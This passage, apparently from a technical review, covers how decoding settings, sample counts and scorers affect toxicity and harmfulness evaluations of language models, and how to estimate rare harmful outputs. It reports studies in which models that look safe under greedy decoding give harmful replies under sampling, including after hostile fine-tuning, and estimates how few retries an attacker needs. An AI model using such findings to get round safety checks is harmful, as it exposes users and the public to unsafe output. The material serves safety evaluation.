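Later papers have changed the sampling settings as well as *K*. Jain and colleagues drew 10 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.7, without top-p truncation. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) drew five at temperature 0.5. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran one set of tests with three outputs at temperature 0.1 and another with 25 at temperature 1.0.

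These protocols can give very different results for the same policy. Suppose a reply is toxic only if it starts with a particular token, which has probability 0.01, and a single safe token has the other 0.99. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one toxic reply under each protocol, assuming no truncation where the paper mentions none.

| Protocol | *K* | Sampling | At least one toxic reply |
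| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saglam and Kalogerias, high temperature | 25 | Temperature 1.0 | 22% |
| Jain and colleagues | 10 | Temperature 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | Temperature 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Saglam and Kalogerias, low temperature | 3 | Temperature 0.1 | Almost 0 |
| Gehman and colleagues | 25 | Top-p 0.9 | 0 |

Most of the difference comes from temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the toxic token's probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A 22% chance of drawing it at least once would then take about 2,500 samples, compared with 25 at temperature 1.

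Saglam and Kalogerias's results show how much this matters for real models. They used the same 1,199 challenging prompts in both sets of tests. GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.591 with three outputs at temperature 0.1 and 0.912 with 25 at temperature 1.0. For Qwen3-4B, a much newer model, the figures were 0.341 and 0.589. Someone who took GPT-2's low-temperature figure from one paper and Qwen's high-temperature figure from another would conclude that the two models were equally toxic. (*K* and temperature changed together here, so the results do not separate their effects.)

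The settings also affect which safety methods seem to work. SASA, which shifts next-token probabilities away from toxic continuations, barely changed GPT-2 Large at the low temperature. At one strength, it reduced the expected maximum from 0.591 to 0.580 at the low temperature and from 0.912 to 0.501 at the high temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at low temperature the most probable token is so dominant that SASA's adjustments hardly matter.

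Li and colleagues' main result should also be read with their sampling settings in mind. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters before and after tuning on human preferences, and found a negligible net change in expected maximum toxicity. It rose slightly when the models first learned to imitate preferred replies, then fell slightly after PPO, or after direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. One likely reason for the small net change is that 5.7% of the preferred replies scored above 0.5 for toxicity, not much less than the 8.6% of rejected replies that did. But five samples at temperature 0.5 provide little evidence about rarer outputs, which may have changed more.

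Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, so it increases toxicity when the toxic replies are improbable and reduces it when they are the most probable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. The share of requests on which a model's five replies did not all get the same verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance) rose from 5–12% with greedy decoding to 13–24% at temperature 1.0. Yet full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, possibly because some replies were too incoherent to help.

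Longer outputs have much the same effect as a larger *K*, because each additional sentence is another chance for something toxic to appear. If every stretch of 20 tokens has an independent 2% chance of containing an insult, a 500-token reply has a 40% chance of containing at least one. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens, but output lengths varied widely. Outputs from bloomz-560m, one of the least toxic models in their multilingual comparison, averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspected that bloomz-560m's low toxicity was partly due to its short, poor-quality outputs.

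Scorers can have their own length limits. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit, so an insult after that point would not have affected the score. Evaluators should set the same maximum reply length as in deployment, and split replies that are too long for the scorer.

### Truncation, and why to run the test twice

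Lowering the temperature makes a rare token less likely, but truncation can remove it entirely. In the table's example, the safe token alone reaches the top-p threshold of 0.9, so the sampler discards the toxic token and can never produce it, however many samples are drawn. Top-k sampling also removes tokens, because it keeps only the *k* most probable at each step. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) used top-k sampling in an otherwise standard test with 10,000 prompts, 25 outputs per prompt and 20 tokens per output. A clean result from such a test may be due to the sampler rather than the policy.

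Truncation can also make RL tuning look more effective than it was. Suppose the first token decides whether a reply is toxic, and tuning lowers the probability of the toxic token from 0.15 to 0.08. Before tuning, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps both tokens because the safe one has probability 0.85. After tuning, the safe token has probability 0.92, so the sampler drops the toxic one. The measured toxic rate falls from 15% to zero. Without truncation, it would fall only to 8%, and 25 samples from the tuned policy would still include at least one toxic reply 88% of the time.

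For this reason, evaluators should run the test twice, with the same prompts, *K*, length limit and scorer:

- A run at the deployment settings estimates what users will see.
- A run at temperature 1 without truncation estimates what the policy itself can produce. This is also the distribution that appears in the standard training objective.

If the run at deployment settings is clean and the other is not, the product may be safe as it stands, but the sampler provides part of the protection. A later change of temperature could remove that protection, and so could anyone who downloads the model and chooses their own settings. Two clean runs are better evidence that training changed the policy, at least for outputs common enough to appear in the sample.

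Without truncation, a long output sampled at temperature 1 will often contain an implausible token that derails the rest, as in the earlier example. Some of the toxic outputs in the untruncated run may therefore be garbled text that users would never see. The easiest way to check is to read the samples with the highest toxicity scores.

### The scorer

Identical outputs can get different scores if the scorer changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with Perspective. One detoxification method, UDDIA, had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 a few months earlier. Rescoring the same outputs gave 0.236, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop.

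They also rescored the outputs behind HELM, a public leaderboard that tested 37 models on 1,000 prompts with five outputs each. HELM was only about six months old, but rescoring moved OpenAI's text-curie-001 from 34th to 23rd place on expected maximum toxicity. Older models had been at a disadvantage because newer ones were scored with a more lenient version of the classifier.

The classifier also determines which prompts count as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many papers score new outputs with the current classifier but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Their "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the current version scores as non-toxic, which makes the models look safer than they would with consistent scoring.

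Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and won't directly support moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, it will be impossible to rescore outputs with Perspective. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February 2026, so a new evaluation needs a different scorer.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An evaluator can use these to check how a new scorer compares with the old one, but not to score new outputs. They find problems with all the main replacements:

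- Detoxify is open, but its training data came from Jigsaw, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change without a change of name, as happened with Perspective.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, but the user supplies the definition of harmful content in a prompt. Results are comparable only if the prompt is the same.

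For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights. A downloaded classifier can't change unnoticed, so it is the better choice for repeated tests during training. It still needs checking on the kind of text it will score. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web texts they checked, but on only 80% of GPT-2's outputs.

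Scores from a new classifier are not interchangeable with Perspective's, even if the two usually agree. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) switched to an open classifier because Google might discontinue the Perspective API. The new classifier's Cohen's kappa with Perspective was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but the two could still give different at-least-once rates on the same outputs. Language model judges have the same problem. When Larsen replaced one judge with another, the share of requests on which Llama 3.1 8B's verdict varied across all temperatures and seeds fell from 32% to 27%.

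Changing the scorer may affect comparisons between models less than it affects the scores themselves. Troshin and colleagues repeated their evaluation with an open classifier and found the same relative results as with Perspective. The HELM reshuffle came from mixing scores produced at different times, which an evaluator can avoid by scoring all the models with one fixed version of the scorer. This requires the original outputs, so Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish them with the scores and the date of scoring. They advise treating earlier results without published outputs as out of date.

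## What greedy scores miss, and when they suffice

Angell and colleagues, whose results for one model appear in the background section, provide the starkest comparison of greedy and sampled outputs. They gave five safety-tuned models the same 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. A judge model rated how much each reply helped with the request on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted replies rated 0.75 or higher as harmful.

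| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B this is 74%, but if each of those requests drew exactly one, only 0.0074% of the model's sampled replies would be harmful. The actual share is at least that high, but it can't be calculated from the at-least-once rate. Someone who asks once faces the per-reply risk, while the at-least-once rate matters more for a user who keeps asking until the model complies, or for a company whose model gets similar requests thousands of times a day.

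Counting failures over many samples also counts the judge's mistakes. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that each additional output is another chance for the judge to flag a harmless reply. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request. The judge's error rate on Olmo-3-7B's replies must be lower, because it would be only about 1 in 50,000 even if every flagged request were a mistake and the mistakes were spread evenly.

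The judge's error rate could be higher on the other models, though. Beyer and colleagues compared the same judge with another on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 24% that depended on which model wrote the replies. They recommend reading the flagged replies, which is feasible here because most requests have few.

### Unsafe outputs behind a safe top token

Only a very inaccurate judge could explain the whole gap between 1.6% and 74%. Most of the gap probably comes from cases like the two-token example in the background section, where the unsafe token has a substantial probability but is never the most probable one.

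*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* examines Booster, a training method meant to keep a model safe even if someone later fine-tunes it on harmful examples. After such fine-tuning, the defended model still looked safe under greedy decoding but gave harmful responses under sampling. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones, although the refusal token was still the most likely.

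Reisizadeh and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods for making a model forget certain news articles. When asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, three of the unlearned models wrote irrelevant text under greedy decoding, such as a line of prayer. But each gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples, even at a temperature of 0.2.

Sampling one correct token can be enough for a model to recover the rest of an answer. Another question asked for the price of a driving test, which was £45.50. After "£", the model gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.18. After that digit, it gave the correct second digit a probability of 0.64. A sample with the correct first digit will therefore often complete the answer, but greedy decoding will miss it if a different token is more probable at the start.

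Some of these successes are guesses rather than memories. In the same experiment, a model trained without the articles also answered 669 at least once in 64 tries, which is a reasonable guess if you know that a new route is replacing the 666. In a separate test on invented authors, a model that had never seen the facts gave a correct answer at least once in 128 tries for 62% of the questions. Unlearning researchers therefore need to compare at-least-once rates with those of a model that can't know the answers. For a toxicity test, the most useful comparison is usually with the same model before tuning.

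Scholten and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers showed no remaining knowledge on any of the questions. With sampling, they could not rule out a leak rate above 10% for 38% of the questions. The 10% threshold applies to the upper confidence limit, so the actual leak rates may well be lower, but the samples did contain correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

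### Greedy scores and sampled averages

Greedy scores work much better when the evaluator only wants an average. The test on invented authors shows this because Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the same models in three ways. They asked 400 questions about 20 authors and drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1, without truncation. An automatic classifier marked whether each answer contained the correct information, so lower scores mean more successful forgetting.

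| Model | Greedy answers | Average over samples | At least one of 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 34.3% | 30.8% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO+ENT | 25.2% | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 11.1% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.8% | 62.2% |

The four models in the middle used different unlearning methods. For every model except the retrained one, the greedy score is within 3.5 points of the sampled average. Two further methods, RMU and SimNPO, also stayed within this range.

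This agreement is partly a coincidence. For the NPO model, Reisizadeh and colleagues separated the 81% of questions with a safe greedy answer from the 19% where the greedy answer leaked the information. Sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7% in the first group and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% in the second. Because the first group is much larger, the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall rate.

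We can write this as a formula. Let *g* be the share of prompts with an unsafe greedy output, *a* the average unsafe rate among samples for the other prompts, and *b* the same rate for the prompts with an unsafe greedy output. Then

$$\text{sampled average} - g = (1-g)\,a - g\,(1-b)$$

With the NPO model's values of *a* and *b*, the right-hand side is zero when *g* is about 22%. The sampled average should be lower than the greedy score when *g* is above that value, and higher when *g* is below it. The rates *a* and *b* will differ between models, so 22% is only a rough guide, but all eight models fit the pattern. The sampled average was lower than the greedy score for the five models with greedy scores of 25% or more, and higher for the three with 19% or less.

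The formula also shows why greedy scores are least reliable for models that are already quite safe. The second term can't be larger than *g*, so when *g* is tiny it can cancel almost none of the first term. In Angell and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy replies to 1.6% of requests. Its average harmful rate over samples could be at most 1.6 points lower, but could be far higher.

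Other experiments fit this only partly. Scholten and colleagues found that the sampled average matched the greedy score for two unlearning methods with middling greedy scores of 0.32 and 0.33. For toxicity, the sampled average was higher than the greedy score in all three models they tested, but each comparison used only one harmful request, which is too few to establish a general rule. In Larsen's much larger set of requests, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, as the previous section described. Sampling can therefore make a safe model's average look better or worse, especially if it makes some replies incoherent.

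A greedy score can be an excellent estimate of the sampled average and still be useless as a guide to the worst output. NPO+ENT, a method Scholten and colleagues designed to make a model's answers less varied, is an example. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, it had the smallest gap between greedy score and sampled average of all eight models, at 0.6 points, yet 128 samples still revealed the answer to 76% of the questions.

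### When greedy decoding is better or worse than a typical sample

Greedy decoding often scores higher than sampling on tests of ability. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this for most of the tasks they tested in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. The simplest explanation is that greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which in effect rounds that token's probability up to 1 and the others down to 0. If a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, it gets 70% right when sampling but 100% with greedy decoding. If the correct answer usually has a probability below half, greedy decoding can score lower than sampling.

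Greedy decoding has a similar advantage in reproducing memorised text. Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage, and the correct token has probability 0.97 at every step. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but a single sample does so only 22% of the time. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared greedy decoding with several sampling methods and found that greedy decoding recovered more training passages than a single sample did. Almost all the sampling methods overtook it within about 3 to 20 attempts, and the slowest needed 81. A privacy evaluator who compared greedy decoding with one sample per passage would conclude that sampling is safer, but this is true only if an attacker makes a single attempt.

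Greedy decoding can also make a capable model look worse than it is. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the reasoning model mentioned in the background section, greedy and sampled accuracy differed by 12 to 18 points because greedy decoding made the model repeat itself. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* reports that on two sets of mathematics problems, 26–32% of greedy outputs failed to finish within the length limit, and most of those had got stuck repeating a phrase. If unfinished solutions count as wrong, greedy accuracy can't exceed about 74%, however good the model is at mathematics.

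The same fault might improve a safety score, since a toxicity classifier would probably rate a harmless phrase as non-toxic no matter how often the model repeated it. Evaluators can easily check for such repetition by counting the outputs that reach the length limit. If the greedy run has many more of these than the sampled run, the two scores measure different kinds of behaviour, and the greedy score is a poor guide to what users will see.

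### Do greedy scores rank models correctly?

Scores that are all too low may still be good enough for choosing between models, as long as they rank the models correctly. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the ranking of unlearning methods was mostly the same across temperatures, top-p values and numbers of samples, and that it matched the ranking under greedy decoding.

Their results on the invented authors support this. Eight models make 28 pairs, and in 27 of them greedy scores and sampled averages put the two models in the same order. The exception is the pair at the bottom of the table, where the retrained model leaked slightly less than BLUR-NPO under greedy decoding but more when sampled.

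Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reversed as the number of samples grew. Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests when there were few samples, but to more requests after 1,000 samples per request. The two models had tied under greedy decoding, at 1.6% each, so the reversal doesn't contradict a greedy ranking.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' data contain reversals of this kind too. LoUK, another unlearning method, leaked the answer in 4.9% of single samples, compared with 10.9% for BLUR-NPO. LoUK was still leaking very slightly less after 64 samples, but after 128 it had leaked the answers to 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for BLUR-NPO. In their test on news articles, BLUR-NPO leaked less than their own method, RULE-NPO, with one sample but more with two.

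These reversals happen when models spread their risk differently over prompts. Suppose model A gives a toxic output 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B does so 5% of the time on 40% of the prompts and never on the rest. B's average rate is 2%, twice A's. With 25 samples per prompt, B is still worse, giving at least one toxic output on 29% of prompts compared with A's 22%. But B can never get above 40%, so A overtakes it at 45 samples and reaches 63% at 100. Greedy decoding would give both models a score of zero, because the toxic output is never the most probable one.

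So the two studies disagree much less than they appear to. Reisizadeh and colleagues stopped at 128 samples, while the reversal in Angell and colleagues' test came at around 1,000 samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues also compared versions of one model, and the same questions are more likely to be hard for versions of one model than for models from different companies.

More importantly, the greedy scores in the test on invented authors contained more information. They ranged from 8% to 34% of 400 questions, which is enough to separate most of the methods. In Angell and colleagues' test, the four safest models gave harmful greedy replies to five, five, three and one of the 313 requests. Even the gap between five and one could easily be due to chance. Apart from the tie, the order matches the one after 10,000 samples, but with so few failures, a different set of requests could have changed it.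 Repeated sampling separated the same four models widely, with rates from 18% to 74%.

Using too many samples can cause the opposite problem, where scores are so close to the maximum that models are hard to tell apart. In the test on news articles, the four leakiest models had average leakage scores between 0.22 and 0.38 with one sample, but their expected maximum scores with 128 samples were all between 0.93 and 0.97. For ranking models, it is best to use a number of samples that keeps scores well away from both 0 and 1, and to check whether the order changes with more samples.

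Larsen's results contain another reversal, this time in consistency rather than harmfulness. With greedy decoding, five repeated runs disagreed on 5.1% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B. At temperature 1, the figures were 23.6%, 22.8% and 18.4%, so Llama went from the most consistent of the three to narrowly the least. This makes sense because disagreement between greedy runs comes from rounding errors and the judge, while at temperature 1 most of it comes from the model's own probabilities.

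### When a greedy run is enough

Drawing one sample per prompt takes about as much compute as a greedy run, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the sampled average, which a greedy run does not. The usual arguments for greedy decoding are that it is repeatable and takes little compute, but it saves compute only when the alternative is drawing many samples per prompt, such as 10,000.

Repeatability is a better argument for greedy decoding. Larsen measured how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B got the same verdict as the majority of repeated replies to the same request. The figure was 98.7% for greedy decoding, 92.5% when the replies came from a mixture of four temperatures, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three replies raised the temperature 1 figure to 94.8%.

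These figures don't show that a greedy reply predicts what sampling will produce. The 98.7% comes from comparing one greedy run with the majority of five greedy runs, so it only measures how consistent greedy decoding is. A majority verdict also ignores rare failures. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20 and complies the other three times, the majority verdict is a refusal, and an evaluator who saw one of the harmful replies would count as wrong.

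Larsen also estimated how quickly an attacker could exploit this inconsistency. For 454 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. For half of these, the expected number of tries before the first harmful reply was two or fewer. Because 20 replies are too few to find most of the rare failures that Angell and colleagues counted, the estimate mainly describes requests that the models answered often.

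Greedy decoding does not always give the same reply to the same request. All five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was also inconsistent, giving different verdicts to identical replies in 9 of the 154 cases where all five Qwen replies matched. An evaluator who needs exact repeatability has to control the hardware settings and the judge as well as the decoding method.

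Greedy decoding is still useful for comparing successive versions of a model during training. Suppose an evaluator draws one sample for each of 1,000 prompts and the toxic rate falls from 4% to 3%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the fall could easily be luck. Greedy decoding removes most of the sampling noise, which makes it easier to spot a sudden failure, such as a bug that makes the model write gibberish. However, a real fall from 4% to 3% might not change any of the greedy outputs.

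A greedy run is also enough if users will see greedy outputs or something very close to them. In the test on invented authors, leakage barely increased with the number of samples when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1. With top-p at 0.2, the sampler always chooses the most probable token if its probability is at least 0.2, so nearly all the samples follow the greedy output. This result applies only to those settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues raised top-p to 1.0 and lowered the temperature to 0.2, leakage returned.

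None of these experiments isolates the effect of RL. Angell et al. and Larsen tested only finished models, not versions from before their safety training. The others studied unlearning, memorisation or hostile fine-tuning. To measure the effect of RL, researchers would need to test the same model before and after RL, using both greedy and sampled decoding with the same prompts and scorer.

The closest evidence is Song and colleagues' observation that alignment training can reduce the variation between samples. If RL does this too, greedy scores should become better estimates of the average as training goes on, but they can still miss a large improvement along the way, as in the two-token example. They can also miss a large loss of safety, as in the Booster experiment, where a model became much less safe while its greedy replies still looked fine.

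A sensible compromise is to use greedy runs for frequent checks and sampled runs for important decisions. With 25 samples for each of 400 prompts, a sampled run takes 10,000 outputs, which most developers can manage for at least the starting and final models. If greedy and sampled scores move in different directions, the sampled scores are the better guide for a product that samples its replies.

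## Estimating toxic outputs too rare for K samples

Suppose a tuned model writes 25 replies to an angry customer and none of them is toxic. If each reply had an 11% chance of being toxic, all 25 would still be non-toxic about 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the toxic rate for this prompt is below about 11%. After 10,000 replies with none toxic, that limit falls to about 0.03%.

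### What a clean sample proves

For a clean sample of *n* outputs, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which such a sample would have probability α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=\alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

If none of *n* samples from a prompt is toxic, the 95% upper confidence bound on that prompt's toxic rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million samples of the prompt, all non-toxic.

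The same reasoning works when *c* of the *n* outputs are toxic. The limit is then the rate at which *c* or fewer toxic outputs would appear with probability α. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and Scholten and colleagues use it in the form

$$p_{\text{upper}} = B(1-\alpha;\; c+1,\; n-c)$$

where *B* is the quantile of a beta distribution with the two parameters shown. One toxic output in 25 gives a limit of 17.6%, more than four times the observed 4%. The bound is exact for any sample size, as long as the outputs are independent.

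It does require the evaluator to fix the toxicity threshold before seeing the scores. For graded scores, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every threshold *t* at once and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

$$\Pr(s>t)\;\le\; \text{observed share above } t \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

If 2 of 25 outputs score above 0.5, the distribution-free bound is 0.08 + 0.245 = 0.325, and the binomial bound is 0.231. The ratio between the bounds is much larger for rare outputs, because the margin added in the distribution-free bound shrinks only with the square root of *n*. After 10,000 outputs with no score above the threshold, the distribution-free bound is 1.2%, about forty times the binomial one. An evaluator who cares about rare outputs should choose a threshold in advance and use the binomial bound.

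When the samples are spread over many prompts, the 0.03% limit applies to the average toxic rate over those prompts. If 400 prompts get 25 clean outputs each, one of them could still have a toxic rate of 11%.

The limits also apply only to the exact wording of each prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In 100 samples per prompt on a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewordings.

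### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer samples. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and a judge marks each output as harmful or not. A harmful output then counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model, and a harmless output counts as zero. The average over all the draws estimates the original model's harmful rate:

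$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i), \qquad y_i\sim q$$

Here π is the original model, *q* is the altered one, and *h* is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because the ratio exactly undoes the change in how often each output appears.

Suppose a model can give only three replies to some prompt:

| Reply | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Ratio |
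| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

About 250 of 500 draws from the altered model will be harmful, and each counts as 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate, and its standard error is 4.5% of that rate. With 500 draws from the original model, the evaluator would see no harmful replies 95% of the time.

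Angell and colleagues tested the method on the models and harmful requests from the previous section. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws to match those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 draws were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for every number of draws, and it helped most with the rarer behaviour.

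This is good evidence for rates that 10,000 samples can measure, but weaker evidence for rarer ones. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, and evaluators need the method most for those requests. Even when one of the 10,000 samples is harmful, the check is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of direct samples.

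The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful outputs that the original model can give. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Suppose the altered model in the example gave reply A a probability of 0.4999 and reply B only 0.0001. In 95% of runs with 500 draws, reply B would never appear, and the estimate would be about 0.00006, which is 40% too low. In most of the other runs, reply B would appear once, with a ratio of 0.4, and raise the estimate to about 0.00086, almost nine times the true value. Hardly any single run would give the correct value, even though the average over many runs would.

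A common check is the effective sample size, which falls when a few large ratios dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues monitor it while they build their altered model. In the example, however, it would not indicate a problem in the 95% of runs without reply B, because all the harmful draws in those runs have the same ratio. The check uses only the sampled outputs, so it can detect unstable ratios among them but cannot show that other outputs are missing.

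Long outputs make the ratios less stable. The ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences build up. If the original model gives each token of a harmful reply 1.05 times the probability that the altered model does, the ratio is about 131 for a 100-token reply and about 17,000 for a 200-token reply.

Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular tokens, for which they had independent reference probabilities. For events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute needed to build the altered model. With 128 draws per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for a typical event of this kind were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough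 to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but too rough to compare two similar models.

Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of every sampled output under both models. Angell and colleagues' version needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. The altered model must run without top-p or top-k truncation, unless the evaluator can show that truncation never removes a harmful output the original model could produce.

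Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the altered one. They generate many outputs in parallel, pause at set points, and group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy some of the more likely ones and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

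Suppose 98 of 100 partial replies begin with a refusal and 2 begin by complying. The evaluator generates 50 continuations from each group, so each continuation in the complying group has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If 5 of those 50 are toxic and none from the refusing group are, the estimated toxic rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that rate, ordinary sampling would find a toxic reply in only about one in five batches of 100 replies.

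Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, so a poor grouping wastes effort but does not distort the average. The same outputs remain usable if the evaluator later changes the definition of "toxic", whereas an altered model built for the old definition may rarely produce outputs that meet the new one. The method still depends on luck early on, because there is nothing to copy if no partial reply begins by complying.

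### Extrapolating from what is common

An evaluator can also estimate a rare output's rate without reweighting, by measuring the rate where it is high enough to observe and extending the trend. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri sampled from a series of blends of Qwen3-4B and a less safe variant. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the blend moved towards the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate.

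They tested this on harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 samples. The task was to distinguish requests that got at least one compliant reply in 100,000 samples from those that got none. The extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, although Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe variant directly, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The result covers only the ranking of requests for one small model, so the estimated rates could still be far off.

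#### From a few prompts to many

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use results from, say, 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 100,000 will be. This differs from predicting the worst of many replies to one prompt, but it matters just as much to a company with many users.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a toxic probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁶. About one prompt in 100 then has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, so we would expect the riskiest of 100 prompts to be near that level. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 therefore shrinks the negative exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a toxic probability of about 1.7%.

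Jones and colleagues do this with a straight-line fit to the ten riskiest prompts. They convert each probability *p* into a score ψ and relate it to *S*, the share of prompts with a higher score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p), \qquad \log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel shape, gives a straight line on this scale.

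In their main tests, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability that any prompt would elicit a specific harmful sentence from a Claude model. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, some starting from only 100 prompts, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

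The probability of a fixed sentence can be computed in a single pass through the model, but harmful replies can take many other forms. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those containing a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

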